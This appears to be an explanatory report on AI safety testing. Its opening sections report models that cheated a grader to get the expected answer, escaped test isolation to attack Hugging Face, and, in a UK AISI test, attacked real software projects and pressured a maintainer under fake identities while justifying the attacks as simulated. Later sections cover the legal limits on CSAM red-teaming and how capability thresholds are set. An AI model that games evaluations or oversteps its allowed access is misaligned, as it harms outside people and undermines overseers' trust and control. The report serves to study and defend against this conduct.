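The test itself contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks then in ExploitGym, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. Most of the models involved had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the public version of the grader also checks how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this.

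OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't used them in these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. An internal team had seen a model reach the internet in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant.

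A test can be more dangerous than the product if some of the model's safeguards are removed. The models attacked Hugging Face in a configuration that the public never used. In a later evaluation based on that incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

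AISI had its own incident the same month. No model had to escape, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the test.

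AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several of the actions nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

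The institute discovered the incident three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and contained it within about an hour. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation while it ran.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, so these rates aren't clean measures of how the two models behave. One model left accounts and instructions online that models in later runs found. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused login details that another lab's model had left in public.

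AISI told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the setup made it look as if the task could only be solved by going out of bounds. These problems explain part of the behaviour, but Mythos 5 sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to test a possible defence of the model, that it thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers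 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### How testers changed their isolation

Other testers had already let models reach real systems by accident. Irregular ran puzzles that it thought were cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The invented name of one target matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

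OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It moved risky work into more tightly sealed environments, separated them further from the internet, and removed shared services that could connect one test to another. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these changes are meant to ensure that breaking through one barrier is no longer enough to reach the internet.

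OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. It had tightened internet access, started monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be standard in the institute's cyber tests. AISI also committed to checking that a model can solve each task by the intended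 route. Australia's government has published guidance on the same problem, *Securing AI testing environments*.

Tighter isolation may lead testers to underestimate what real attackers would achieve with the same model, because attackers can look things up and download tools. Testers can make the test somewhat more realistic by putting approved tools and copies of reference material inside the sealed environment, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need. I think this limitation is acceptable for routine tests, because a slightly low score does less damage than an attack on someone outside the test.

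Better-behaved models would also help, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting routes into the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to use them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Later in September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests offered different opportunities to misbehave, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. AISI's incident report had already concluded that good containment shouldn't depend on a model keeping within its limits on its own.

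## How is child-exploitation risk tested when the material is illegal?

Developers mostly test this risk indirectly, because a test that succeeds in producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may be a crime. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government said that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they try to test whether a model can produce CSAM, so they can't find out when a safeguard fails or confirm that a repair has worked.

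In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies the law on AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn said that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that abusers don't.

### What US law forbids

*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) identifies two federal statutes as the most important. Section 2252A bans knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing "child pornography", the older term for CSAM. Since 2003, the statute's definition has included computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child. Section 1466A bans producing, distributing or possessing obscene images of minors, and applies even if the child in the image doesn't exist.

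Congress passed the 2003 changes after the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the First Amendment protects "virtual" images made without any real child, unless they are obscene. The Court reasoned that producing such an image records no crime and creates no victim.

As Pfefferkorn reads the law, the government can ban an AI-generated sexual image of a child if it shows an identifiable real child, if the model's training data included real abuse images, or if the image is legally obscene. A tester can't be sure of any of these beforehand. The model might produce a real child's face, and there may be nobody who knows everything in its training data. Obscenity depends partly on community standards, which a company can only guess at.

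Good intentions offer little legal protection. Pfefferkorn describes knowing possession of photographic CSAM as effectively a strict-liability offence, meaning prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty motive. A company's lawyers also have few past cases to guide them on the obscenity statute, Section 1466A. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn found only 138 court decisions that cited it, compared with 7,475 that cited Section 2252A.

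A US appeals court ruling in August 2026 narrowed the law slightly, but not in a way that helps testers. Federal prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using an AI image generator to produce abuse images, possessing and distributing them, and sending such material to a minor. The court considered only the possession charge. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), the court held that the First Amendment protects private possession of such images at home, provided they depict no real person and stay there.

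The lower court had refused to dismiss the other charges (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). The appeal ruling doesn't protect a company that generates test images on its own servers, because the company is producing the images and isn't doing so in anyone's home. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify how its older decisions apply to generative AI.

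### The argument over a safe harbour

US federal law has no safe harbour for companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet stated conditions. When Mithani wrote in September 2025, the only group with federal authority to handle CSAM was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of it from technology companies.

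Arkansas's law on possession has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal charges. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks other states to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", which would remove the risk of state charges but not federal ones.

The uncertainty also discourages work that may be legal. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Mithani that it would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material.

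Pfefferkorn's preferred solution is a short federal law that protects companies when they red-team their models for CSAM. Some quicker options are weaker:

- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It did something similar in 2022 for security researchers who might otherwise have broken computer-crime law.
- The president could issue an executive order. A later administration could cancel this or the Justice Department's policy.
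- Individual companies could reach private agreements with the department, but that would be slow and would leave out everyone without an agreement.

The main worry about a broad exemption for testers is that someone caught with illegal images could claim they were checking a model's safeguards, which would be hard to disprove. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it.

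This would stop a stranger from inventing the excuse after an arrest. It wouldn't stop an abuser from taking a job as a tester, so a company would also need to vet its staff, log every test and control who can see the results. The rule would also leave independent academics and volunteers who build free models unprotected unless a company hired them. I think that's acceptable for a first law, because nobody can test these models for CSAM safely at present, and Congress could add other testers once it had seen how the companies behaved.

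Pfefferkorn has also met a political objection in Congress: safer red teaming would help big technology companies when they ought to be punished. But a safe harbour could cover only testing and still let victims sue companies over their released products.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal bill for a testing safe harbour and no Justice Department policy protecting testers. Congress has dealt with related problems. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reported in June that two senators were adding several bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would let victims sue companies that host CSAM and others that target people who create and spread abusive images.

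A narrower bill, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, suggests what one might look like. It would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement. Each company would need a contract with an agency and would have to meet specific security requirements (BillTrack50, *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, 2025). The bill moved from the Senate to the House in May 2026. Testers could face the same two conditions, which would also partly address the worry about impostors.

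### The UK's testing defence

British law is simpler on this point because it already bans making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM, whether or not a real child appears in it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, adds an offence aimed at the tools used to make such material and a way to protect authorised testers. These two provisions come into force separately.

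The offence covers anyone who makes or adapts a program, electronic file, online service or other thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or who possesses or supplies such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. Managers who consent to a company's offence can also be guilty. This part of the Act wasn't in force in late August 2026.

According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the offence targets offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse images, so it isn't meant to catch ordinary AI companies. The Act doesn't exempt AI developers by name, though, so their protection comes from the words "made or adapted for use". A general-purpose model that an abuser misuses was not made for that purpose. A tester who keeps an optimised model to study it is less clearly protected, because the offence forbids possessing such a model.

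The testing defence is meant to solve this. A government minister may make regulations that give authorised people a defence for investigating whether a technology was made to create illegal material, or testing whether it could be used to do so. The defence can cover CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The minister has had this power since 29 June 2026, but the defence applies only once the regulations exist and the tester is authorised.

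The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The foundation finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Ministers could also authorise officials in the Home Office or another department to test models.

Parliament has to approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and suspend a tester, and the regulations can make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government has also promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards for sensitive data, stop illegal content from leaking and look after the researchers.

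These provisions don't require developers to apply for authorisation or test anything, and under the Act the minister "may" create the defence but doesn't have to. The Home Office minister in the Lords called the clauses "vital in safeguarding the public", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). But a company that doesn't want to know what its model can do could avoid both the testing and the fee by not applying.

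The UK's approach handles impostors better than a general exemption would, because testers need permission before they start. But it could be slow. If each authorisation took four months and a company released a new image model every three months, authorisations would always lag behind releases unless each one covered a series of models. The defence also applies only to British offences, so an American company would still have to consider US law before sending any results to the US.

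### What testers can do lawfully

Refusal is the easiest behavior to test. Testers send a request that the model should decline and check the answer. The test produces nothing illegal if the model refuses, but a failure can produce illegal material, and failures are the results testers most need to study.

Text carries less legal risk than images in the United States because both federal statutes described above concern visual depictions, though obscenity law can still apply to written material. In Britain, possessing written advice about sexually abusing children is an offence. A tester who got a chatbot to write such advice and kept the transcript might therefore need the new defence too.

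Within those limits, testers can examine conversations that are dangerous even if no one has made an image. They can check whether a model would help an adult win a child's trust to abuse them, write a story that sexualises a child, or continue a romantic role play after the user appears to be a child. These tests need several turns, since a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user builds up to it gradually.

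The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends basing tests on how offences really happen, testing in several languages as abusers' tactics change, and staying within the law. This advice is sound, but realistic testing can conflict with the law, which has to come first.

A company can test some of an image generator's safeguards without making an image. Most hosted services check a request before passing it to the generator. If testers disconnect the generator, they can log which requests get past the check without producing any pictures. This shows how well the check works, but not what the generator would have done. Testers would still want legal advice, because asking for illegal material might count as an attempt to obtain it. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks states to clarify the law on attempts.

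Developers can also check the training data against lists of digital fingerprints taken from known abuse images, then remove and report any matches. An American bill introduced in 2025 would encourage this (Office of Senator John Cornyn, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). The comparison works well for images that the authorities have already found, but it can't detect images that nobody has reported.

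Another approach is to test harmless abilities separately. According to Mithani, Thorn reasons that a model that can depict children and can also depict adult nudity should be presumed capable of producing sexual images of children. Researchers call this ability to combine separate ideas compositionality. Testers need only check for each ability and never ask for the combination.

Such a test is deliberately cautious, because it flags a model that has both abilities as dangerous even if the model is bad at combining them. That would be a serious flaw in a weapons threshold, because the developer might add expensive protections for no reason. It seems acceptable for CSAM, because the more accurate test is illegal and a developer can act on the result by removing adult content from a model that doesn't need it.

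Work that involves the material itself has to go through an authorised body. This gives developers better evidence than a stand-in test, but the results arrive slowly and often in summary form, as with the high-level results Anthropic gets from the US government's nuclear-risk tests. An engineer who would normally change a model and retest it the same day may have to wait for another organisation to reply.

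Researchers would like to check whether a model can produce illegal material by inspecting its inner workings, without asking it to produce anything. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, sets out 15 open problems in protecting children from misuse of AI and describes this use of interpretability as unexplored. Current methods for extracting training images from a model don't help much either, because testers would have to prompt for illegal images.

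### Is it enough to clean the training data?

Removing known abuse images from training data is necessary, but a model trained on none could still produce them, because it can combine concepts it learned separately. For example, a model can draw a purple giraffe on a bicycle without having been trained on a picture of one.

A developer might therefore try to remove one of the parts. A team including Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, studied how thorough this would have to be. The team used an automatic filter to remove about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children. When the team then asked for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, the model could still produce it.

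Developers should probably worry more about how many pictures of children remain after filtering than about the percentage removed. A filter that removes 94% would leave 600,000 pictures in a collection of 10 million, which is plenty for a model to learn from, but only 60 in a collection of 1,000. Kale and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model needs a critical number of examples of a concept before it can combine that concept with others.

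Redmiles described the results as preliminary, and the combination tested was easy. Photographs of children in glasses are common, while a developer can try to keep both abuse images and adult pornography out of the data. The experiment shows that a developer can't treat removing most of the material as proof of safety. It doesn't show that a model filtered for both kinds of image would produce CSAM, and nobody can legally test whether one would.

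Filtering is also limited by imperfect detection tools, the size of the datasets and the harm to people who check uncertain images, according to Kale and colleagues. If a company finds abuse material after training, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive. Cheaper methods try to remove a concept from a finished model, but they offer only probable protection.

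I still think filtering is worth doing even where it offers no guarantee. Keeping abuse images out of the training data avoids using a victim's photographs again. It may also make the model worse at producing such material, which matters most for models that the developer can't supervise after release.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it. People can then use it on their own computers, where the developer can't read requests, block outputs or close accounts. Most of the safeguard tests described above are of little use for such a model, because people may run it without the safeguards.

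Users can also train the model further. The UK government's factsheet describes offenders who adapt ordinary models with abuse imagery or pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous webpage linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. A developer who tested only the original model would have learned very little about those versions.

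Tests of these models before release should establish whether the underlying ability exists and how hard it would be for someone to add it. Researchers have proposed models that lose their usefulness when people retrain them for a forbidden purpose. Kale and colleagues note that building this resistance often requires training on the task to be blocked, which is illegal in this case. A cautious developer may have to leave out all adult sexual content and accept complaints from adults with lawful uses for it.

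Websites that host other people's models also can't legally test them by prompting for CSAM, and thousands of new models, apps and services appear every day. A host can read a model's description, look at the examples and respond to reports, but someone selling an abusive model is unlikely to describe it honestly. The UK's new offence should help, because prosecutors won't need to find an image if they can show what the model was made for.

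### What companies promise and disclose

The main industry standard is Safety by Design, a set of principles published in 2024 by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology. The principles cover the development, release and maintenance of generative models. Companies that sign up promise to keep abuse material out of training data, assess child safety before release and respond to new misuse afterwards. Signatories include Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site that hosts image models.

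The principles include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM, which Thorn rates as one of the most significant protections available. Companies have therefore promised testing that US law may forbid them to do properly, and each has to work out for itself how thoroughly it can test within the law.

Mithani found that companies rarely discuss red teaming for child sexual exploitation in public, possibly because they fear legal trouble. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's own experts do this red teaming and continue to assess what its models can do. Anthropic had written about its commitment to the principles without describing its method.

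Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an abuser choose a model or get past its safeguards. But a company could safely publish how many attempts its testers made, in which languages, how many of those attempts failed and how long the repairs took. Without those figures, a parent or regulator cannot tell a company that tests thoroughly from one that signed a pledge and did nothing more.

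Outside researchers can't fill the gap. Kale and colleagues report that there is no public benchmark for tools that detect harmful requests and outputs in this area, and no standard set of test material. Nobody can compare companies' models on CSAM the way SecureBio can in biology, by giving each model the same virology questions and comparing the scores. The public therefore has only a company's word that it is safer than its rivals.

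### Grok and the evidence from outside the tests

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of others without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that this happened on a mass scale and that the images included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Musk put restrictions on Grok and on X, the social network where many people use it. Some countries banned the chatbot, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page, and authorities abroad opened investigations.

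In response to the scandal, the US Senate also unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which is meant to strengthen protection against sexual exploitation with AI, and sent it to the House. Pfefferkorn used the case to call for immediate hearings on a safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes a New York Times article in which Pfefferkorn argued that companies like xAI should do more to prevent such images, and that current law deters them from the necessary testing.

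Both halves of that argument seem right, but the law can't explain the whole failure, because many of the images were of adults. A company can test whether its model will undress adult volunteers in photographs used with their permission, which involves no CSAM. If the model does it, the company has good reason to doubt its protections for children. It isn't publicly clear whether xAI's tests missed the problem or xAI knew about it and released the feature anyway.

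Grok became a scandal because much of the abuse happened in public. Most abusers are more careful to avoid notice, so the best regular evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation. It confirmed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies it found 13 in 2024. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into Category A, the most severe class in British law. Across 2024 and 2025, the foundation assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos.

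The foundation's other figures are harder to interpret. Reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025, but each report refers to a webpage, which can hold one image or hundreds. The number of individual images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the share in Category A, the most severe, rose from 41% to 56%.

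These numbers cover only what analysts found, so they can rise when analysts search harder, and they leave out anything an abuser keeps private. They also don't show which model made an image or whether its developer had tested it. Better searching alone can't explain the growth in video, which fits the general improvement in video generators. If a company tested only still images in 2024, its testing was out of date a year later.

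### The effect on testers

Testers who review sexualised images of children may develop post-traumatic stress, a risk unlikely to arise from reading a model's answers about viruses. Researchers have documented this kind of harm among content moderators, police officers and people who label data, and Kale and colleagues say its effects on red teamers still need study.

Employers can reduce reviewers' exposure by having a program send the requests and make a first judgement, and by using review software that blurs an image until the reviewer chooses to see it. People are still needed because image models often fail on requests unlike anything in an automated test, and finding those requests takes human imagination. Text-only work can also be harmful, since someone has to read what the model wrote.

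Strain on reviewers affects the quality of the results as well as staff welfare. A tired or distressed reviewer may miss a violation, and a team with high turnover will lose the experience it needs to find them. A safe harbour would make the problem worse in one respect, because more people would see real failures. If Congress passes one, it should make support for testers a condition, as the UK's expert group may recommend.

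### What counts as a pass

No output of CSAM is acceptable, but a test without failures can only put an upper limit on how often a model might fail, and lowering that limit takes many more attempts. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each answer, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A program could check the answers faster, but any violations it missed would weaken the result. If it detects only 80% of violations, 3,000 attempts with none flagged support a limit of about 1 failure in 800 at the same confidence level, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a perfect checker.

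Even these figures are reliable only if the testers' attempts resemble those of real abusers. They usually don't, because testers work within the law and abusers share what works with one another. A test that finds no failures therefore covers only the methods the testers tried, and a serious abuser may succeed more often.

Developers can combine several safeguards to get a failure rate lower than they can measure directly. Suppose a model accepts 1 harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter catches 99% of what gets through. If the two fail independently, about 1 harmful request in 100,000 succeeds. But a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter. If the filter catches only half of those requests, the rate is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times worse. Testers need to check the safeguards together, because multiplying the separate results can make the system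 look much safer than it is.

Repeating a test after a repair also provides limited information. Suppose a team makes 5,000 attempts and two succeed. The company fixes both weaknesses and repeats the same attempts, and none succeeds. This confirms the repairs, but the company made them knowing which attempts had succeeded. It needs new attempts to learn whether similar weaknesses remain.

There is no agreed public standard for passing these tests. I think the most defensible standard would require no failures in a stated number of new attempts to misuse the model, made by people who understand how abusers work. Any failure would block release until the company had fixed it and tested again. The company would publish the number of attempts to show how large the test was. After release, it would treat a confirmed user report as seriously as a failure found in testing.

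A pass should also depend on whether the model still helps with legitimate requests. A chatbot that refused every message mentioning a child would get a perfect safety score, but it would also fail to help a teacher worried about a pupil, a parent asking about a rash, and an adult survivor who wants help writing to the police. Testers can measure these mistakes with lawful conversations, so the law is no reason to leave them out.

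## Where is the line drawn between acceptable and too dangerous?

Developers first define the line in words rather than numbers, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's main biological threshold requires "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's requires a model to "significantly help", but neither policy specifies how many more people would have to succeed for the help to meet the threshold.

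### The thresholds as written

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, such as terrorism with a known pathogen, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones, and Google separates severe harm (its Critical level) from harm that is significant but not severe (its Tracked level).

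| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the whole job through connected equipment | Not stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated biological one made without human help |
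| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Obtaining and using weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
| Google, Tracked | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | A material risk of CBRN attacks that do significant harm |
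| Google, Critical | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's "novice" and the science graduate in Anthropic's example both start with some knowledge. Most participants in the 2025 laboratory trial were undergraduates with little laboratory experience. A model that helped only people with a biology degree could therefore cross both companies' thresholds without changing the result of such a trial. Google describes attackers by their resources instead of their training, so its wording also covers a group that knows no biology but can afford to hire a biologist.

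The skill level matters because it determines how many people a model could help. Suppose one person in ten million would try to carry out a mass attack if they knew how. Among 50 million people with a relevant technical background, five would try. Among 500 world-leading specialists, the chance that even one would try is about 1 in 20,000. This is why companies worry about help with known weapons, even though a novel weapon could kill far more people.

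Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most specific of the six. The scenario is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, but none of the few hundred specialists who could currently make the project work. A model crosses the line if it can take the specialist's place through the whole project. Testers could, in principle, test this on a harmless project by giving one team the specialist and another the model. It is less clear how to test a threshold that relies on a word like "meaningful".

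OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattack describe what the model can do, so testers can check them without recruiting novices or choosing a comparison year. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google asks whether a model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, which again depends on who is attacking and what they could have done without the model.

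### Compared with what?

Whether a model is judged too dangerous can depend entirely on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 10% of a group can complete a difficult task with a new model, compared with 2% using the tools of 2021, 3% using the best AI models of 2023, and 9% using other models already on sale. The new model multiplies the success rate by five compared with the 2021 tools, by about three compared with the 2023 models, and by 1.1 compared with the models already on sale.

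Comparing a new model with other current models shows how much difference one more release would make. But a threshold based on this comparison can let danger build up unnoticed. If ten releases in a row each raise the success rate by 10% over whatever is already public, none of them looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline reveals this increase. However, every good model will eventually exceed a threshold set this way, and a company then can't use it to identify which of them would add the most risk.

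OpenAI and Google use the old baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, then consider rival models when deciding whether its protections are good enough. Google reasons that if equally capable public models have few protections, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

This reasoning is sensible, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's standards. OpenAI tries to limit the effect with three conditions. If it has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, it may relax its own only if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it stays more protective than the rival. Staying more protective than a company with almost no protections would be easy, so the main safeguard is the condition about overall risk, which is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

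The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold gets harder to recreate every year. Testers can block AI tools for a comparison group, as they did in the 2025 trial, but they can't easily remove the papers, videos and AI-written web pages that have appeared since 2021. A comparison group using today's internet will probably do better than people could have done in 2021, so the measured uplift will be smaller than the uplift the threshold describes.

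### From words to scores

OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra show how a company applies this wording to reach a decision. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical know-how is likely to hold novices back, so it uses four troubleshooting tests for the High level. It sets an indicative threshold for each test using the scores of human experts.

Three of these tests appeared earlier, under biological testing: the virology questions, the altered published procedures and the procedures scientists wrote up from their own work. The fourth is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. They test knowledge that is obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. The questions are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

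| Test | Indicative threshold | Source of the threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% | Yes |
| Published procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% | No |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | Expert consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% | Only after adjustment |
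| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% | Yes |

Astra's raw scores are over the line on two of the four tests. OpenAI reports three because it adjusts the scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer, which also puts Astra over the line on the know-how test.

Astra's raw score on that test works out at 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score at 54, so it declined to give a full answer to 16 questions. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have needed to know the answers to 10 of those 16. Guessing at random among the four options would have given it about four more correct answers, for a total of about 42 (70%), below the threshold. But it got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer right (86%), so 10 of the 16 seems well within its reach unless the refused questions were much harder.

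Excluding refusals, as SecureBio does, gives that same 86% and also puts Astra over the line. The method doesn't change the verdict on the virology test. OpenAI quotes SecureBio's score of 57.8% for a pre-release version. That score is between OpenAI's raw and adjusted figures and far above 31%.

So OpenAI's count of three is probably right, but most of the correction would have been unnecessary if the company had run the four High tests on its helpful-only version of Astra. OpenAI's own framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI reported the helpful-only version's scores on the tests for the Critical level, but the published High results come from a version that refused more than a quarter of the know-how questions.

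### A refusal can look like an ability

Counting refusals as correct answers is a reasonable way to avoid underrating a model's danger, but it makes the scores a poor basis for comparing models, because training a model to refuse more often raises its danger score. A model that refused every question would score 100% even if it knew no biology.

OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. A commentary on the release, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, goes further and says that the tests lowered its author's estimate of Astra's abilities, because a huge advance in every field should have moved the scores more.

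That is a fair reading of the trend, but it is irrelevant to whether Astra is too dangerous. A model can be dangerous without being much better than its predecessor, particularly when the predecessor was already at the High level.

OpenAI has no published rule that scoring above the line on two or three of the four tests makes a model High. It weighs the scores, along with how sound each test is, in what its framework calls "holistic judgment". OpenAI applied the High protections to Astra as a precaution. It thinks that the know-how test and the one with unpublished procedures may be close to saturation, and it is considering retiring both. Astra would then be far above the line on one remaining test, virology, and well below it on the other, published procedures.

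### Why the 80th percentile?

A model at the 80th percentile outscores about four in five of the experts who took the test. That result relates only indirectly to OpenAI's threshold, which is about what a novice can do. The assumption seems to be that a novice's main problem is having no expert to ask, so a model as good as a strong expert could provide the missing help. That is plausible for some steps of a project, but most of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with a very capable adviser.

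Setting the line at the 80th percentile of experts is a judgment call that biology doesn't settle. A company could argue for the average expert, because ordinary supervisors help beginners all the time, or for the best expert, because a serious attacker might need exceptional help. In virology the choice hardly matters now, because Astra scored more than twice the expert average. It could matter on the published procedures, where Astra is 9 to 13 points below the line and might have crossed one set at a lower percentile.

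The lines are also less exact than they look. The 36.4% line, for example, is based on the scores of only 12 scientists. If they were a random sample of scientists in their fields, there is about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 came from the bottom four-fifths, which would put the true 80th percentile above the best score in the group. Astra's margin on this test is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter, but a model that scored 38% could not be placed on either side of the line with any confidence.

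The know-how test instead bases its line on the most common expert answer to each question. Groups that vote usually do better than their typical member. For example, five people who each get 70% of true-or-false questions right, and make their mistakes independently, would score about 84% by majority vote. The line on this test may therefore be stricter than on the others. This is also the only test where the treatment of refusals changed the result.

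### Lines without human scores

A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert create something new, and OpenAI has no human scores to use as the threshold for this. Its tests are proxies for several parts of biological design. The model predicts the results of experiments scientists have already done, and a computer compares the predictions with the real measurements.

| What the test stands in for | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best score |
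|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering biological carriers | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how changes to a protein affect it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
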